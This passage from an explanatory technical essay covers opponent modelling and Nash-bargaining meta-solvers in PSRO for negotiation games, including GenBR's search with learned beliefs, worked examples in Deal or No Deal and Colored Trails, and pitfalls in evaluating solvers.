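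The tree branches on what Alice sees, so simulations with different guesses about Bob share the same counts and totals for as long as his offers match. Suppose Alice has one proposal left. In half the guesses, Bob would accept the book alone, so asking for the hat and the balls would earn her 10 points. In the other half, he would refuse anything without the hat and the book, so the most she can get is 3 points for the balls. With shared totals, asking for the hat and the balls averages 5 points and asking for only the balls averages 3, so she asks for both. If the search built a separate tree for each guess, it would find 10 points in one tree and 3 in the other, and value her position at 6.5. She cannot achieve that average without knowing which Bob she is facing before she chooses.

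Keeping one guess for a whole simulation also lets the search account for what Alice will learn later. Only a stubborn Bob refuses twice, so in the part of the tree that follows two refusals, every simulated Bob is stubborn and taking the balls has the best total. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) describes an approach that needs less computation because it freezes the current belief while planning. The simulated opponent then draws each move from the same mixture, whatever he did earlier in the simulation. Zhu and Lin attribute suboptimal play to this inconsistency.

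In the hat dispute, a planner with a frozen belief overestimates the chance that Bob gives up the hat. Bob either holds out or yields, with even odds, and a yielding Bob gives up the hat on his first or second turn with equal chance, so he gives it up half the time overall. The planner puts the chance at 25% on his first turn and, if he refuses, at 50% on his second, because the refusal doesn't raise its estimate that he is holding out. Together, these give a 62.5% chance. The planner therefore values the probing policy, which waits two turns and then settles for the balls, at about 7.4 points, when it actually earns 6.5.

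### Training the three networks

In each round of PSRO, GenBR starts with new policy, value and generative networks and trains them over 10,000 games. At the start of each game, the program draws Bob's policy from σ and keeps it fixed to the end. Only Alice learns, and she runs the full search on each of her turns. Each game adds examples to three stores of data.

The policy network trains on her information states paired with the visit shares that the search produced. It learns to predict these shares, which makes it useful for guiding the next search. The value network trains on the same information states paired with her final score, to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

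The generative model trains on information states paired with the true world state. This state is available for training because the program deals Bob's values, even though Alice never sees them during play. If Bob wants the hat in 73% of the games that look the same to Alice, then predicting 73% gives the lowest average loss for that information state, so ordinary supervised learning pushes the model towards the correct belief. The examples come only from games against σ, so the belief is correct only for opponents drawn from σ.

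Better networks improve the search, which then produces better training data. To keep this loop stable, the search uses a copy of the networks that the program refreshes every 200 games.

In Deal or No Deal, the generative model has one output for each of the three kinds of item, and each output assigns a probability to every value from 0 to 10. GenBR draws the three values separately, so they often don't make the whole pool worth 10 points. When they don't, GenBR replaces them with the nearest set of values that does.

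This shortcut can distort a belief. Suppose that in the game with one book, one hat and three balls, Bob's offers leave two equally likely possibilities. He values either the book at 3, the hat at 7 and the balls at 0, or the book at 7, the hat at 0 and each ball at 1. Drawing each item's value separately gives eight combinations, and only two of them total 10 points. Correction moves two more onto one of the real possibilities, but the other four become something else, such as 5 for the book and 5 for the hat. Even if every output were perfectly trained, half of the guesses would therefore be values that Bob's offers have ruled out.

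### Earlier searches of this kind

Once Bob's policy is fixed, Alice faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent acting in an environment whose state it cannot fully see. The hidden state is Bob's values together with his policy. Silver and Veness introduced POMCP, the search that GenBR builds on, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. POMCP starts every simulation from a state drawn from the current belief and keeps statistics for each history of actions and observations. Silver and Veness proved that with a correct belief and a suitable exploration constant, the value estimates converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows. The theorem doesn't cover GenBR directly, because GenBR uses a different selection formula and a network's estimates in place of the ends of games, but it helps explain why the search depends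 so much on the belief.

POMCP stores its belief as a collection of sample states, or particles. After each real move, it picks a particle, simulates one step and keeps the result only if the simulated observation matches the real one, repeating this until it has enough particles. This requires no formula for the probabilities, and Silver and Veness used it to plan in a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states. However, the particles can lose variety, and this is worse in bargaining because Bob's values never change during a game. If no particle with his true values survives an early round, none can appear later unless the program adds random noise. A typical turn in Deal or No Deal has about 23.5 legal moves, so against a random Bob only about one particle in 24 would survive each offer. GenBR's generative model avoids the problem because it samples a new state from Alice's current information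 each time.

*Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) introduced the practice of building the tree from what a player knows, searching trees of information sets in games with hidden information. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) added AlphaZero's networks and ran the search against a fixed program to measure how badly the best possible opponent could beat it. The method, approximate best response, has a copy of the program's policy and computes the exact probability of every hidden state before sampling from them. It doesn't start its simulations from the real hidden state, because the resulting policy would act on information that a player making a best response wouldn't have.

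The neural-network version of this method achieved between 86% and 97% of the gain of an exact best response against fixed opponents in two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. In a much larger poker game with a restricted set of bets, it won 8.71 of a possible 8.80 big blinds per game from an opponent who played at random. But it won only 1.61 of a possible 2.33 against an opponent who always called, while an older method with a hand-written poker rule won 2.31. A search can therefore miss much of the possible gain even when its beliefs are exact and its opponent is simple, and this risk also applies to GenBR.

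In step 3 above, GenBR treats the modelled policy as a fact about the environment. Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022) rejected this approach in *BRExIt*, on the grounds that it produces brittle responses, especially when the model is imperfect. In BRExIt, the opponent model only supplies the priors at the opponent's turns. The search starts with replies that have high probability under the model, but as simulations accumulate it can find a better reply for the opponent and plan for that instead. With the same computing time, agents trained this way in Connect4 beat those trained by the same method without opponent models.

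Connect4 has no hidden information, and one player's win is the other's loss, so it is clear what counts as a better reply for the opponent. In a negotiation, the search would have to assume what Bob is trying to achieve. He might want the highest score for himself, an even split, or just not to lose to Alice. GenBR needs no such assumption, because a policy specifies Bob's actions without specifying his goals. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* describes the two earlier methods as limited, approximate best response to games where exact beliefs can be computed and BRExIt to games with no hidden information. Learned guesses are meant to remove both restrictions, but they introduce the brittleness that Hernandez and colleagues warned about.

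### Turning a pool of policies into one negotiator

When training ends, Alice has a pool of policies and a mixture over them, but she has to play her opponent as a single agent. Li and colleagues describe four ways to get one agent from the pool.

The simplest is to draw one policy from her own mixture at the start of each game and follow it throughout.

Self-posterior sampling draws a new policy at every decision, with probabilities that depend on how likely each policy was to make Alice's own moves so far. Suppose her mixture gives equal weight to holding out and yielding, and she kept asking for the hat on her first turn. A holding-out policy always does this and a yielding one does it half the time, so on her second turn she draws the holding-out policy with probability two thirds. Overall, she keeps asking for the hat on both turns in half of her games (0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5), the same as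 if she had drawn one policy at the start. If she went back to even odds for the second draw, she would keep asking on both turns in only 37.5% of games. The equivalence between updated redrawing and a single draw at the start follows from a theorem that Harold Kuhn published in 1953.

A third way is to average the policies at each information state, weighted by these same probabilities, and play that average. This gives the same behaviour as self-posterior sampling without first drawing a policy.

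Alice doesn't keep a belief about who Bob is in any of these three methods. Her policies may respond to his offers, which are part of their input, but the choice among policies depends only on her own past moves. The fourth method, which Li and colleagues call rational planning, keeps GenBR running during real games. At each turn, Alice updates her joint belief about Bob's values and policy, then uses it to run the search. This method takes the most computing time, with 300 simulations before each move.

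Li and colleagues trained 112 agents that differed in their meta-strategy solver, in the quantity the search backed up, and in how the final agent was extracted. After tournaments among the agents, they chose four to play against people. The two chosen for competitiveness used self-posterior sampling, and the two chosen for cooperation and fairness used search during play. But of these four, only the two that searched during play also backed up the Nash product, so comparing the pairs cannot show how much the search during play contributed.

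### Do better guesses lead to better scores?

Li and colleagues tested the guesses about the opponent's values separately from the search. They trained responses to three fixed opponents in Deal or No Deal, using the same search but different sources for the guesses. For comparison, they included a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning method that learns from experience how good each move is and plays without searching.

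| Method | Source of the guesses |
|---|---|
| Cheat | The opponent's true values |
| Exact | The exact belief, by Bayes' rule |
| Learned | GenBR's generative model |
| Uniform | Any legal set of values, with equal chance |
| Bad 1 | Always the first legal entry in the database |
| Bad 2 | Always the last legal entry in the database |
| DQN | No guesses and no search |

One opponent moved at random. Another was a DQN trained to respond to the random player, and the toughest was a DQN trained by playing against itself.

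Cheating and exact beliefs gave the best results. Uniform guessing did worse than both but better than the two bad models. The learned model started level with uniform guessing, as expected of an untrained network, and improved until it did about as well as the exact belief. It therefore captured most of the benefit of knowing the opponent's values, and its imperfect sampling of them did little harm.

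In *Combining Deep RL and Search with Generative Models for Game-Theoretic Opponent Modeling*, a conference poster by Li, Lanctot and colleagues, the agents that searched reached high scores within a few training games. DQN needed many more games to match the search with uniform guesses against the two weaker opponents, and it still hadn't matched it against the self-play opponent after 20,000 games. The plots' scales run from roughly 5 to 8 points against the random opponent but from about 1 to 10 against the self-play one, where a poor response loses far more points.

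Comparing the methods by number of training games favours the search, though, because an agent that runs 300 simulations on each of five turns can simulate 1,500 continuations in a single game, whereas DQN plays the game once. Hernandez and colleagues compared their methods at equal computing time, which is a fairer test of efficiency. The extra simulations less easily explain the result against the self-play opponent, since DQN stayed behind even with far more games, but the experiment doesn't show how DQN would have performed with the same amount of computation.

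The experiment also provides little evidence about the large games for which Li and colleagues designed the generative model. They counted only 142 possible sets of values per player across all of Deal or No Deal, which is why they could include exact beliefs in the comparison. With 20 policies in the pool and five offers from Bob, an exact belief takes at most 142 × 20 × 5 = 14,200 probabilities. Alice can also see the items, and with one book, one hat and three balls, only 21 sets of values are possible for Bob, so 2,100 probabilities are enough.

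The game's 13 trillion information states don't change this, because they come mostly from the many possible sequences of offers. The computation needed for exact beliefs depends on the number of hidden possibilities behind a single information state. The large poker game in *Approximate Exploitability* has about 44 trillion information states, and before any shared cards appear a player has to consider 1,225 pairs of cards that the opponent might hold. Timbers and colleagues still used exact beliefs there. The Deal or No Deal experiment shows that learned guesses can match exact beliefs where both are available. It doesn't settle whether the approach works in domains where older methods fail, and Li and colleagues say only that it "may be capable of scaling" to them.

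### An opponent who is not in the pool

In the experiment above, the agents trained and were tested against the same opponents. A new opponent may behave like none of the policies in the pool, and an agent cannot detect this with Bayes' rule, which only moves probability among policies that already have some.

People often open high and then come down. Suppose Bob makes two hard offers followed by three softer ones, and the pool still contains only the firm and soft policies from earlier, which make hard offers with probability 0.7 and 0.1 on every turn. After the two hard offers, Alice is 98% sure that he is firm. Her confidence falls to 94% after the first softer offer and 84% after the second. After the third, on his fifth and last turn, she still gives 64% to the firm policy. Neither policy describes Bob, yet Alice's belief looks confident for most of the game, and her search plans from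 that belief.

Zhu and Lin allow a more cautious update. They raise each weight to the power 1/β before turning the weights into probabilities, and ordinary Bayes' rule is the case β = 1. With β = 2, Alice would be 81% sure that Bob is firm after his two hard offers, and two softer offers would lower this to 39%. Her belief reacts faster when Bob changes course because old evidence fades with each update. GenBR uses the ordinary rule, which is correct if Bob follows one policy from the pool. Neither version can add a policy that is missing from the pool. HOP, a planning method, infers the other player's goals instead of choosing from a list of policies.

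Deterministic policies create another difficulty. The policies that Li and colleagues' training added to the pool always take the move the value network rates highest, so each gives that move probability 1 and every other move 0. If a person makes an offer that none of these policies would have made, Bayes' rule gives them all probability 0. The pool may still contain the random policy that PSRO started from, which would then receive all the probability. Alice would plan as though her opponent were choosing offers at random, when he had only made an unusual one. Giving every move a small minimum probability reduces this problem, but the program's belief after a surprising offer then depends heavily on how large that minimum is.

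Mistakes of this kind can lose Alice points because the search treats Bob's moves as chance. If she is almost certain that he will give up the hat on his last turn, she has good reason to refuse his offers until then. If he turns out to be stubborn, she gets nothing, when she could have taken 3 points at any time. A broader pool makes such errors less likely, as long as the prior gives substantial weight to the policies that resemble the people she will meet. The meta-strategy solver sets those weights.

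## Does it help to train against opponents chosen by Nash bargaining?

A Nash bargaining solver gives the most weight to policies that produce high, balanced scores when they play together, so each new policy trains against such partners. In Li and colleagues' experiments, these solvers tended to find outcomes with less waste or higher total scores, while other solvers came closer to a Nash equilibrium. However, a bargaining solver doesn't make the new policy cooperative, because a policy that maximises its own payoff may do best by exploiting a cooperative partner.

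### From a payoff table to a target

The solver works from the empirical game, which in the hat dispute is a table with four cells: 0–0 if both players hold out, 10–3 or 3–10 if only one does, and an average of 6.5 each if both yield.

The target is a lottery over the cells. If *x*ₖ is the probability of cell *k*, and player *i* scores *u*ᵢₖ there, the player's expected score *u*ᵢ(*x*) is the sum of *x*ₖ × *u*ᵢₖ over all cells. With two players, Li and colleagues maximise the logarithm of the Nash product:

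*g*(*x*) = log(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) + log(*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂).

The logarithm of the product peaks at the same lottery as the product itself, but its peak is easier to find. Suppose a lottery gives weight *w* to the cell where both yield and the rest to deadlock. Each player expects 6.5*w* points, so the product is 42.25*w*². The product rises slowly at first, reaching only 10.6 at *w* = 0.5, and then more steeply. Functions that curve upwards like this can have several peaks, and a program that climbs uphill may stop at a low one. The logarithm, 2 log *w* plus a constant, rises steeply at first and then flattens out.

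The same is true for any table. Expected scores change in a straight line as the probabilities change, the logarithm of a straight line always bends downwards, and a sum of curves that bend downwards does too. In symbols, if the lottery moves in a direction *v*, and *u*ᵢ(*v*) is the rate at which player *i*'s score changes, the second derivative of *g* is

−[*u*₁(*v*)² ÷ (*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁)² + *u*₂(*v*)² ÷ (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂)²],

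which is never positive. So *g* is concave, and any local peak is also the highest point.

Li and colleagues climb to it by projected gradient ascent:

1. Start with equal probability on every cell.
2. Compute each cell's slope, by dividing each player's score in that cell by the player's current expected gain and adding the results.
3. Add a small multiple of the slope to the cell's probability.
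4. Replace the new numbers with the nearest set that are all non-negative and add up to 1.
5. Repeat, and return the best lottery found along the way.

In the hat dispute, both players expect 4.875 points at the start. The slope is 0 for deadlock and 13 ÷ 4.875 = 2.67 for each of the other cells. With a step size of one eighth, one step removes deadlock from the lottery and gives each of the other cells a probability of one third. Both players then expect 6.5 points, which gives the highest possible product, 42.25. The best lottery is not unique, because a coin toss between the two lopsided deals gives the same product.

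### How long the climb can take

Li and colleagues prove that after *t* steps the best value of *g* found so far falls short of the maximum by at most

*u*max × *N* × √|Π| ÷ (κ × √(*t* + 1)).

Here *u*max is the highest score available to any player, *N* is the number of players and |Π| is the number of cells. The proof assumes that every cell gives every player at least κ more than disagreement does.

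With two players, 20 policies each, a top score of 10 and κ = 1, the table has 400 cells and the bound is 10 × 2 × 20 ÷ √(*t* + 1), or 400 ÷ √(*t* + 1). To guarantee a Nash product within about 10% of the best, *g* has to be within 0.1 of its maximum, which takes 16 million steps. Each step only needs some arithmetic on 400 cells, though, and the bound covers the worst possible table. Li and colleagues also give a tighter bound for a variant that multiplies the probabilities by a factor in each step instead of adding to them. It replaces √|Π| with √(2 log |Π|), which is 3.5 instead of 20 here, and cuts the number of steps to about 480,000.

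The assumption about κ is strong, because it requires every pair of policies in the pool to give both players more than the disagreement payoff. The hat dispute violates it, since two players who hold out get exactly the disagreement payoff. The climb still succeeded there, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. The guarantee is also weaker when a pair only just beats disagreement. If κ falls from 1 to 0.1, the bound on the number of steps rises a hundredfold.

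Where a game has no obvious disagreement payoff, Li and colleagues set it below the lowest score the player can get. This satisfies the assumption that gains are positive, but it can also change the target. For example, one pair of policies might score 12–2 and another 6–6. With a disagreement point of 0 for both players, Nash's rule picks a lottery that gives the 12–2 pair a weight of 25%. The weight rises to 50% with −6 for both players, and to 100% with −18. As the disagreement point falls, a player's proportional gain varies less between deals, and the solver comes closer to maximising the total score. A designer who lowers *d* to keep gains positive may therefore lose some of the fairness that Nash's rule was chosen for.

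### Joint lotteries, independent mixtures and equilibria

The solver described so far chooses a joint lottery, which can coordinate the players. Li and colleagues also built a solver that gives each player an independent mixed strategy, and others that choose the correlated equilibrium with the highest Nash product.

They compare targets using Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people choose a concert separately and want to attend the same one. Say meeting at Bach is worth 3 to Alice and 2 to Bob, meeting at Stravinsky is worth 2 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and going to different concerts is worth nothing. The joint lottery that maximizes the product of their average payoffs sends both to Bach half the time and to Stravinsky the other half. Each then averages 2.5, so the product is 6.25.

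Independent mixtures can't do this. If Alice and Bob each toss their own coin, they miss each other half the time. They do best by picking one concert and always going to it, for a product of 6. The calculation is also harder, because each expected score now contains Alice's probabilities multiplied by Bob's, and the straight-line argument fails. In this game the product has two peaks, one at each concert, and an ascent that starts from even odds reaches neither. If Alice leans slightly towards Bach, her expected score rises exactly as fast as Bob's falls, so the product's slope is zero and the ascent stays where it started, with 1.25 points for each player. Li and colleagues therefore offer no convergence guarantee for this version.

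The third approach keeps the joint lottery but requires that no player gain by disobeying its recommendation. The concert lottery already meets this requirement, since anyone who disobeys ends up alone. The requirement rules out the lottery that the climb reached for the hat dispute. When Alice's recommendation is to yield, Bob is equally likely to be holding out or yielding. Yielding earns her 4.75 points on average and holding out earns 5, so she would disobey. She would obey if the lottery had both players yield at most 30% of the time. Several lotteries can still tie for the highest Nash product, and Li and colleagues suggest choosing the most evenly spread one.

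When two players train against a joint lottery, they lose the coordination it provided. Alice trains against Bob's policies in the proportions that the lottery gives them, but she doesn't see the result of its coin toss. In the concert game, she faces a Bob who picks each concert half the time. Bach then earns her 1.5 points on average and Stravinsky earns her 1, so she learns to go to Bach. Bob learns to go to Stravinsky for the same reason, and they end up at different concerts. With three or more players, some coordination survives because each learner faces several opponents, whose policies the lottery can still coordinate with one another.

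### A cooperative target in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma the best response goes against the target even without a coordination problem. Alice and Bob each choose once whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the pool contains both cooperation and defection for each player, and disagreement is worth 0. Mutual cooperation has a Nash product of 9, a coin toss over who gets to defect has a product of 6.25, and mutual defection has a product of 1. The joint bargaining solver therefore puts all its weight on mutual cooperation.

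Alice now trains against a Bob who always cooperates. She earns 3 points if she cooperates and 5 if she defects, so she learns to defect, and so does Bob. Defection was already in the pool, so the payoff table stays the same, the solver returns the same target, and the loop stalls at mutual cooperation. This is not a Nash equilibrium, since each player could gain 2 points by defecting, which gives a NashConv of 4. A solver that looks for Nash equilibria would have stopped at mutual defection, with a NashConv of 0 but only 1 point for each player.

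A typical PSRO run wouldn't get even that far, because it starts with a policy that chooses at random. The best response to random play is to defect, so after one round the pool contains the random policy and defection. Two random players average 2.25 points each, which is the best balanced outcome available, so the solver makes random play the target. The best response is again to defect, and the loop stalls without adding a policy that reliably cooperates. The solver can only choose among policies that training has produced, and payoff-maximising training doesn't favour cooperation here.

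Even when the pool contains cooperative policies, the finished agent may not cooperate. If the designer draws the agent's policy from the target mixture, the agent cooperates, earning 3 against a copy of itself and 0 against a defector. If the agent instead searches for the best response to that mixture during play, it defects. When two agents that search this way play each other, the search predicts 5 points for each, but each gets 1.

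Requiring the target to be a correlated equilibrium avoids the stall but rules out cooperation in this game. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so neither player would obey a recommendation to cooperate, and mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) proves that a version of PSRO with such solvers converges to a correlated equilibrium, or to a coarse correlated equilibrium, where players decide whether to obey before hearing the recommendation. The unconstrained bargaining target has no such convergence guarantee.

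A stall isn't always a bad result. In the Traveler's dilemma, a pool that begins with both players naming 5 adds the policy of naming 4, then stalls with 5 as the target. Both players score three times as much by naming 5 as they do in the equilibrium, and Wang and Wellman say one might reasonably prefer this outcome.

Bargaining targets can also lead to useful new policies. In the hat dispute, the lottery that gives each deal a one-third chance makes Bob hold out a third of the time and yield otherwise. Alice can respond by probing, which means waiting two turns and then settling for the balls if Bob hasn't given up the hat. Against this Bob, she averages 5.3 points by yielding, 6.7 by holding out and 7.7 by probing. Training could therefore lead her to probe, which had no advantage when the target was the 10–3 equilibrium. The new target makes the outcome more efficient, because a probing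 Alice always reaches a deal with either kind of Bob and no points are wasted. The outcome still isn't fair, because she takes the hat from every Bob who is willing to yield.

### Trading chips in Colored Trails

Li and colleagues tested the solvers on Colored Trails, a negotiation game played on a grid of coloured tiles. Each player holds some coloured chips and tries to get close to a flag. Moving onto a neighbouring tile uses up a chip of that tile's colour, so a player with the wrong colours needs to trade.

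In the three-player version, two proposers each offer to exchange chips with the third player, the responder. The responder sees everyone's chips. The proposers see the responder's chips but not each other's. After the responder accepts one offer or rejects both, everyone moves as far towards the flag as their chips allow. A player's score is 10 points for each leftover chip minus 25 for each remaining step to the flag, and the payoff is the change in this score over the game.

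For example, a player who starts three steps from the flag with four chips has a score of −35. If the chips' colours allow only one step, the final score is −20, a gain of 15. If swapping one chip for another makes the whole route possible, the final score is 10, a gain of 45. The player could also give away the spare chip and still gain 35. So there is often something to bargain over, but the proposers also have to compete, because the responder can make only one trade.

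The game has so few moves that it needs no tree search. Li and colleagues trained the responses with DQN and with a variant that picks moves at random, favouring those with higher estimated value. This kept the comparison focused on the solvers. They also tested whether the policies worked on boards held back from training.

An earlier team had hand-written strategies for this game that together covered the Pareto frontier. Li and colleagues tested how close PSRO could get to the frontier without those strategies. They measured the Pareto gap, the shortest distance from the agents' expected payoffs to the frontier, averaged over boards.

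The joint Nash bargaining solver came closest to the frontier, beating the next best solver by 3 points. This lead is modest, since 3 points is less than a third of the value of one chip. Li and colleagues also report that bargaining-based solvers made up five of the six best, although their list of solvers contains only four.

The result fits the earlier examples. A proposer whose offer doesn't benefit the responder is likely to lose the trade, so even a purely selfish proposer has reason to look for exchanges that help both sides. Players in a prisoner's dilemma have no such incentive. Having three players may also matter, because a joint lottery can then keep some of its coordination during training.

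The Pareto gap doesn't measure fairness. In the hat dispute, the 10–3 deal and the fair coin toss both have a gap of zero, while the mixed equilibrium, in which each player averages 4.6 points, has a gap of 2.7. The gap doesn't measure stability either. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also has a gap of zero, even though each player would gain by defecting. The experiment is therefore evidence that bargaining targets can reduce waste, but it provides little evidence about whether they divide the gains evenly or produce agreements that selfish players would keep.

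Li and colleagues also plot the agents' average payoffs over the rounds of training on individual boards. The payoffs moved towards the frontier, though not in a straight line. The more detailed set of plots comes from a solver that picks the pair of policies with the highest total score, so it shows that PSRO can make progress in this game without a bargaining target.

### Twelve benchmark games

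Before the negotiation experiments, Li and colleagues ran 16 solvers on 12 standard games. Six were zero-sum (including several kinds of simplified poker), two gave both players the same payoff, and four were general-sum. The games were small enough to calculate NashConv exactly, so no deviations were missed.

Most of the solvers reduced NashConv faster than uniform weighting did. Li and colleagues recommend three in particular for competitive games:

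- Regret matching keeps track of how much more each policy would have earned than the mixture the solver was using, and plays policies in proportion to these regrets.
- Projected replicator dynamics shifts weight towards policies that earn more than the current mixture, but keeps a minimum weight on every policy.
- ADIDAS starts from random play and gradually removes the randomness to approach a Nash equilibrium. It samples entries from the payoff table and never has to store the whole table, which saves memory as the pool grows.

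Solvers based on correlated equilibrium also reduced NashConv surprisingly well in competitive games, but some became unstable or failed as the table grew.

Nash bargaining is of little use for choosing training opponents in a two-player zero-sum game. The players' total payoff is fixed, so if their disagreement payoffs are equal, the product of their gains over those payoffs is highest when they break even. Every lottery over policies that averages to a tie is therefore equally good, however easy those policies are to beat.

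Bargaining targets had an advantage in Sheriff, a general-sum game in which a smuggler loads a cargo and offers the sheriff a bribe not to inspect it. Each illegal item is worth 5 points to the smuggler if it gets through, but if the sheriff finds it, the smuggler pays the sheriff a fine of 1 point. An inspection only moves points from one player to the other, while letting illegal goods through creates points that a bribe can divide. The bargaining and social welfare solvers reached much higher total scores than most of the others. Regret matching and projected replicator dynamics did best on NashConv, although progress was noisy and several solvers behaved erratically.

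Tiny Bridge is a cooperative game in which two partners each hold two cards from an eight-card deck, bid towards a contract and receive the same score. All four bargaining solvers came close to the best possible total, but so did the social welfare solver, regret matching and projected replicator dynamics. This is weak evidence for bargaining in particular, because when two players always get the same payoff, their interests don't conflict and maximising the product of their payoffs is the same as maximising the total.

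How well the new policies respond to the chosen opponents can matter as much as the choice of solver. In three-player Leduc poker, NashConv was about ten times smaller when the program computed exact best responses than when it trained them with DQN.

### A better pool, or a better choice from it?

Li and colleagues point out that they used each solver both to choose the training targets and to choose the mixture that they scored. A good benchmark score may therefore mean that the solver built a better pool of policies, or only that it picked a better mixture from the pool it had.

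Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, showed how misleading this can be. One of their examples is a zero-sum game with three strategies, A, B and C. C beats A by 3 points, B beats C by 2, and B beats A by 0.1, so B is the best choice overall. Two runs start with A, one using a Nash equilibrium solver and the other uniform weighting. The table gives the NashConv of each solver's mixture over the pool.

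| Round | Pool from the Nash run | Scored by Nash | Pool from the uniform run | Scored by uniform | Scored by Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | A | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | A, C | 4 | A, C | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 0 | A, C | 2.73 | 4 |

In round 2 the pools are identical, but uniform weighting looks better because it scores 3 instead of 4. In round 3 the uniform run appears to improve again, but only because it has added C a second time, which shifts the weights. Scoring both pools with the Nash solver removes these apparent gains. Wang and colleagues call this the consistency criterion and found that several earlier PSRO studies had violated it.

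The same thing happened in poker. In Leduc poker, projected replicator dynamics clearly outperformed the Nash solver when each run was scored with its own solver, but there was hardly any difference when both were scored with the Nash solver. Scoring both with projected replicator dynamics restored a smaller lead. The error can also make a solver look too weak. In Kuhn poker, uniform weighting had already found the important strategies while its own score still suggested slow progress.

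Their ideal measure is the lowest NashConv of any mixture in the pool, because it doesn't depend on one solver's choice. Calculating it usually takes too much computation in large games, so they suggest scoring every pool with whichever of the competing solvers finds the most stable mixtures.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the choice of solver can make two training runs look different even when both learned the same strategies. Suppose both runs end with the same pool, containing cooperation and defection for each player. The bargaining solver picks mutual cooperation, for a total of 6 points and a NashConv of 4, while the Nash solver picks mutual defection, for a total of 2 points and a NashConv of 0. The first run therefore looks better on welfare and the second on stability.

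Li and colleagues' benchmark results fit this pattern, since bargaining solvers did well on total scores and regret matching did well on NashConv. Part of either advantage may come from how the solvers pick mixtures. If they scored the Colored Trails agents in the same way, the 3-point lead could also come from the choice of mixture as well as from better policies. This matters a great deal for the claim that training against bargaining targets leads to better policies, but less to someone who only wants a finished agent and will use the solver's own mixture.

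More recent work has not settled the question. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding system write new solvers, with separate code for choosing training targets and for choosing the mixture to score. The best program used different rules for the two jobs, but a simplified version that used one rule for both did slightly better on games outside the training set. It ranked among the top three in all 18 games. But the researchers judged solvers only by how much players could gain by deviating, mostly in competitive games, and did not compare any bargaining solvers. They leave cooperative general-sum games to future work.

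Wang and Wellman compared training runs in a negotiation game by taking the final pool of policies from each run and comparing total scores under the same five measures, including the best pair of policies in the pool, a Nash equilibrium and the uniform mixture. They didn't test a Nash bargaining solver, but they found that total scores rose under every solver they tried when new policies also took the other player's payoff into account.

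## What changes when the agent itself maximises the Nash product?

Training Alice against cooperative partners doesn't stop her from exploiting them, because each new policy still maximises her own score. Li and colleagues changed that goal directly by changing the value that the tree search backs up, and Wang and Wellman did so by changing the reward that each new policy learns from.

### Four values to back up

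In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, Li and colleagues trained agents with four versions of the backed-up number. If *r* is the agent's final score and *r*′ is the other player's, they are:

- own payoff: *r*
- inequity aversion: *r* − 0.5 × max(*r*′ − *r*, 0)
- social welfare: *r* + *r*′
- Nash product: *r* × *r*′

They wanted variety because the strongest best response isn't always a good addition to the pool. It may overfit to the policies already in it and play badly against others, and in a bargaining game another competitive policy may not help.

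The table shows what Alice's search would back up for four results in the game with one hat.

| Alice's score, Bob's score | Own payoff | Inequity aversion | Social welfare | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 30 |
| 3, 10 | 3 | −0.5 | 13 | 30 |
| 2, 7 | 2 | −0.5 | 9 | 14 |
| 0, 0 (no deal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Alice maximises social welfare or the Nash product, she is indifferent about who gets the hat, so she has no reason to risk a deadlock over it. The two goals differ when the deal with the largest total has a lopsided split. If a 6–6 deal were also available, only the Nash product would favour it.

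With inequity aversion, Alice now prefers no deal to the 3–10 split, so she would hold out for the hat to the end. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed this kind of formula in 1999, with penalties for being behind and for being ahead. Li and colleagues kept only the penalty for being behind, and one of the two agents they later selected as most competitive used it.

### Scoring the other side of the deal

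Alice can't see Bob's values, but each simulation in her search starts from a sampled world state that includes a complete set of values for him. When the simulated game ends in a deal, the program adds up what Bob's items are worth under those values to get his score, then multiplies it by Alice's. The average over many simulations estimates the expected product under her belief. When the search stops before the end of a game, the value network has to predict this expected product.

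Suppose Bob will accept any deal that gives him the book, and Alice is deciding whether to claim the hat and all three balls or leave him one ball. If he values the book at 3, the hat at 7 and the balls at 0, the products of their payoffs are 10 × 3 = 30 and 9 × 3 = 27, so she should take all the balls. If he values the book at 7, the hat at 0 and each ball at 1, the products are 10 × 7 = 70 and 9 × 8 = 72, so she should leave one. Leaving a ball gives the higher expected product only if she thinks the second set of values is more than 60% likely.

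If Alice maximised only her own score, she would take every ball whatever she believed about Bob's values, and wrong guesses about them could mislead her only about how he will act. When she maximises the Nash product, wrong guesses also mislead her about which deals are good.

The Nash product can reach 100 in this game, while a single score can't exceed 10. Li and colleagues therefore raised the exploration constant *c* from 20 to 100 when the agent maximises the product, and cut the learning rate of the policy and value networks to a quarter.

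Two copies of the most cooperative agent, which backed up the Nash product, averaged 6.67 points each when playing each other. Copies of the two competitive agents averaged about 5. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the product, because the agents also differed in other ways, including whether they searched during play.

### Averaging products or multiplying averages

Nash's rule multiplies the players' expected scores, whereas the search averages the products of their final scores. The difference between the two is the covariance of the scores:

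E[*u*₁ × *u*₂] = E[*u*₁] × E[*u*₂] + Cov(*u*₁, *u*₂).

The covariance is negative when one player tends to do well at the other's expense, and positive when they tend to do well or badly together.

| Outcome | Average scores | Expected product | Product of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between 10–0 and 0–10 | 5, 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 4–4 for certain | 4, 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Coin toss between 8–8 and no deal | 4, 4 | 32 | 16 |
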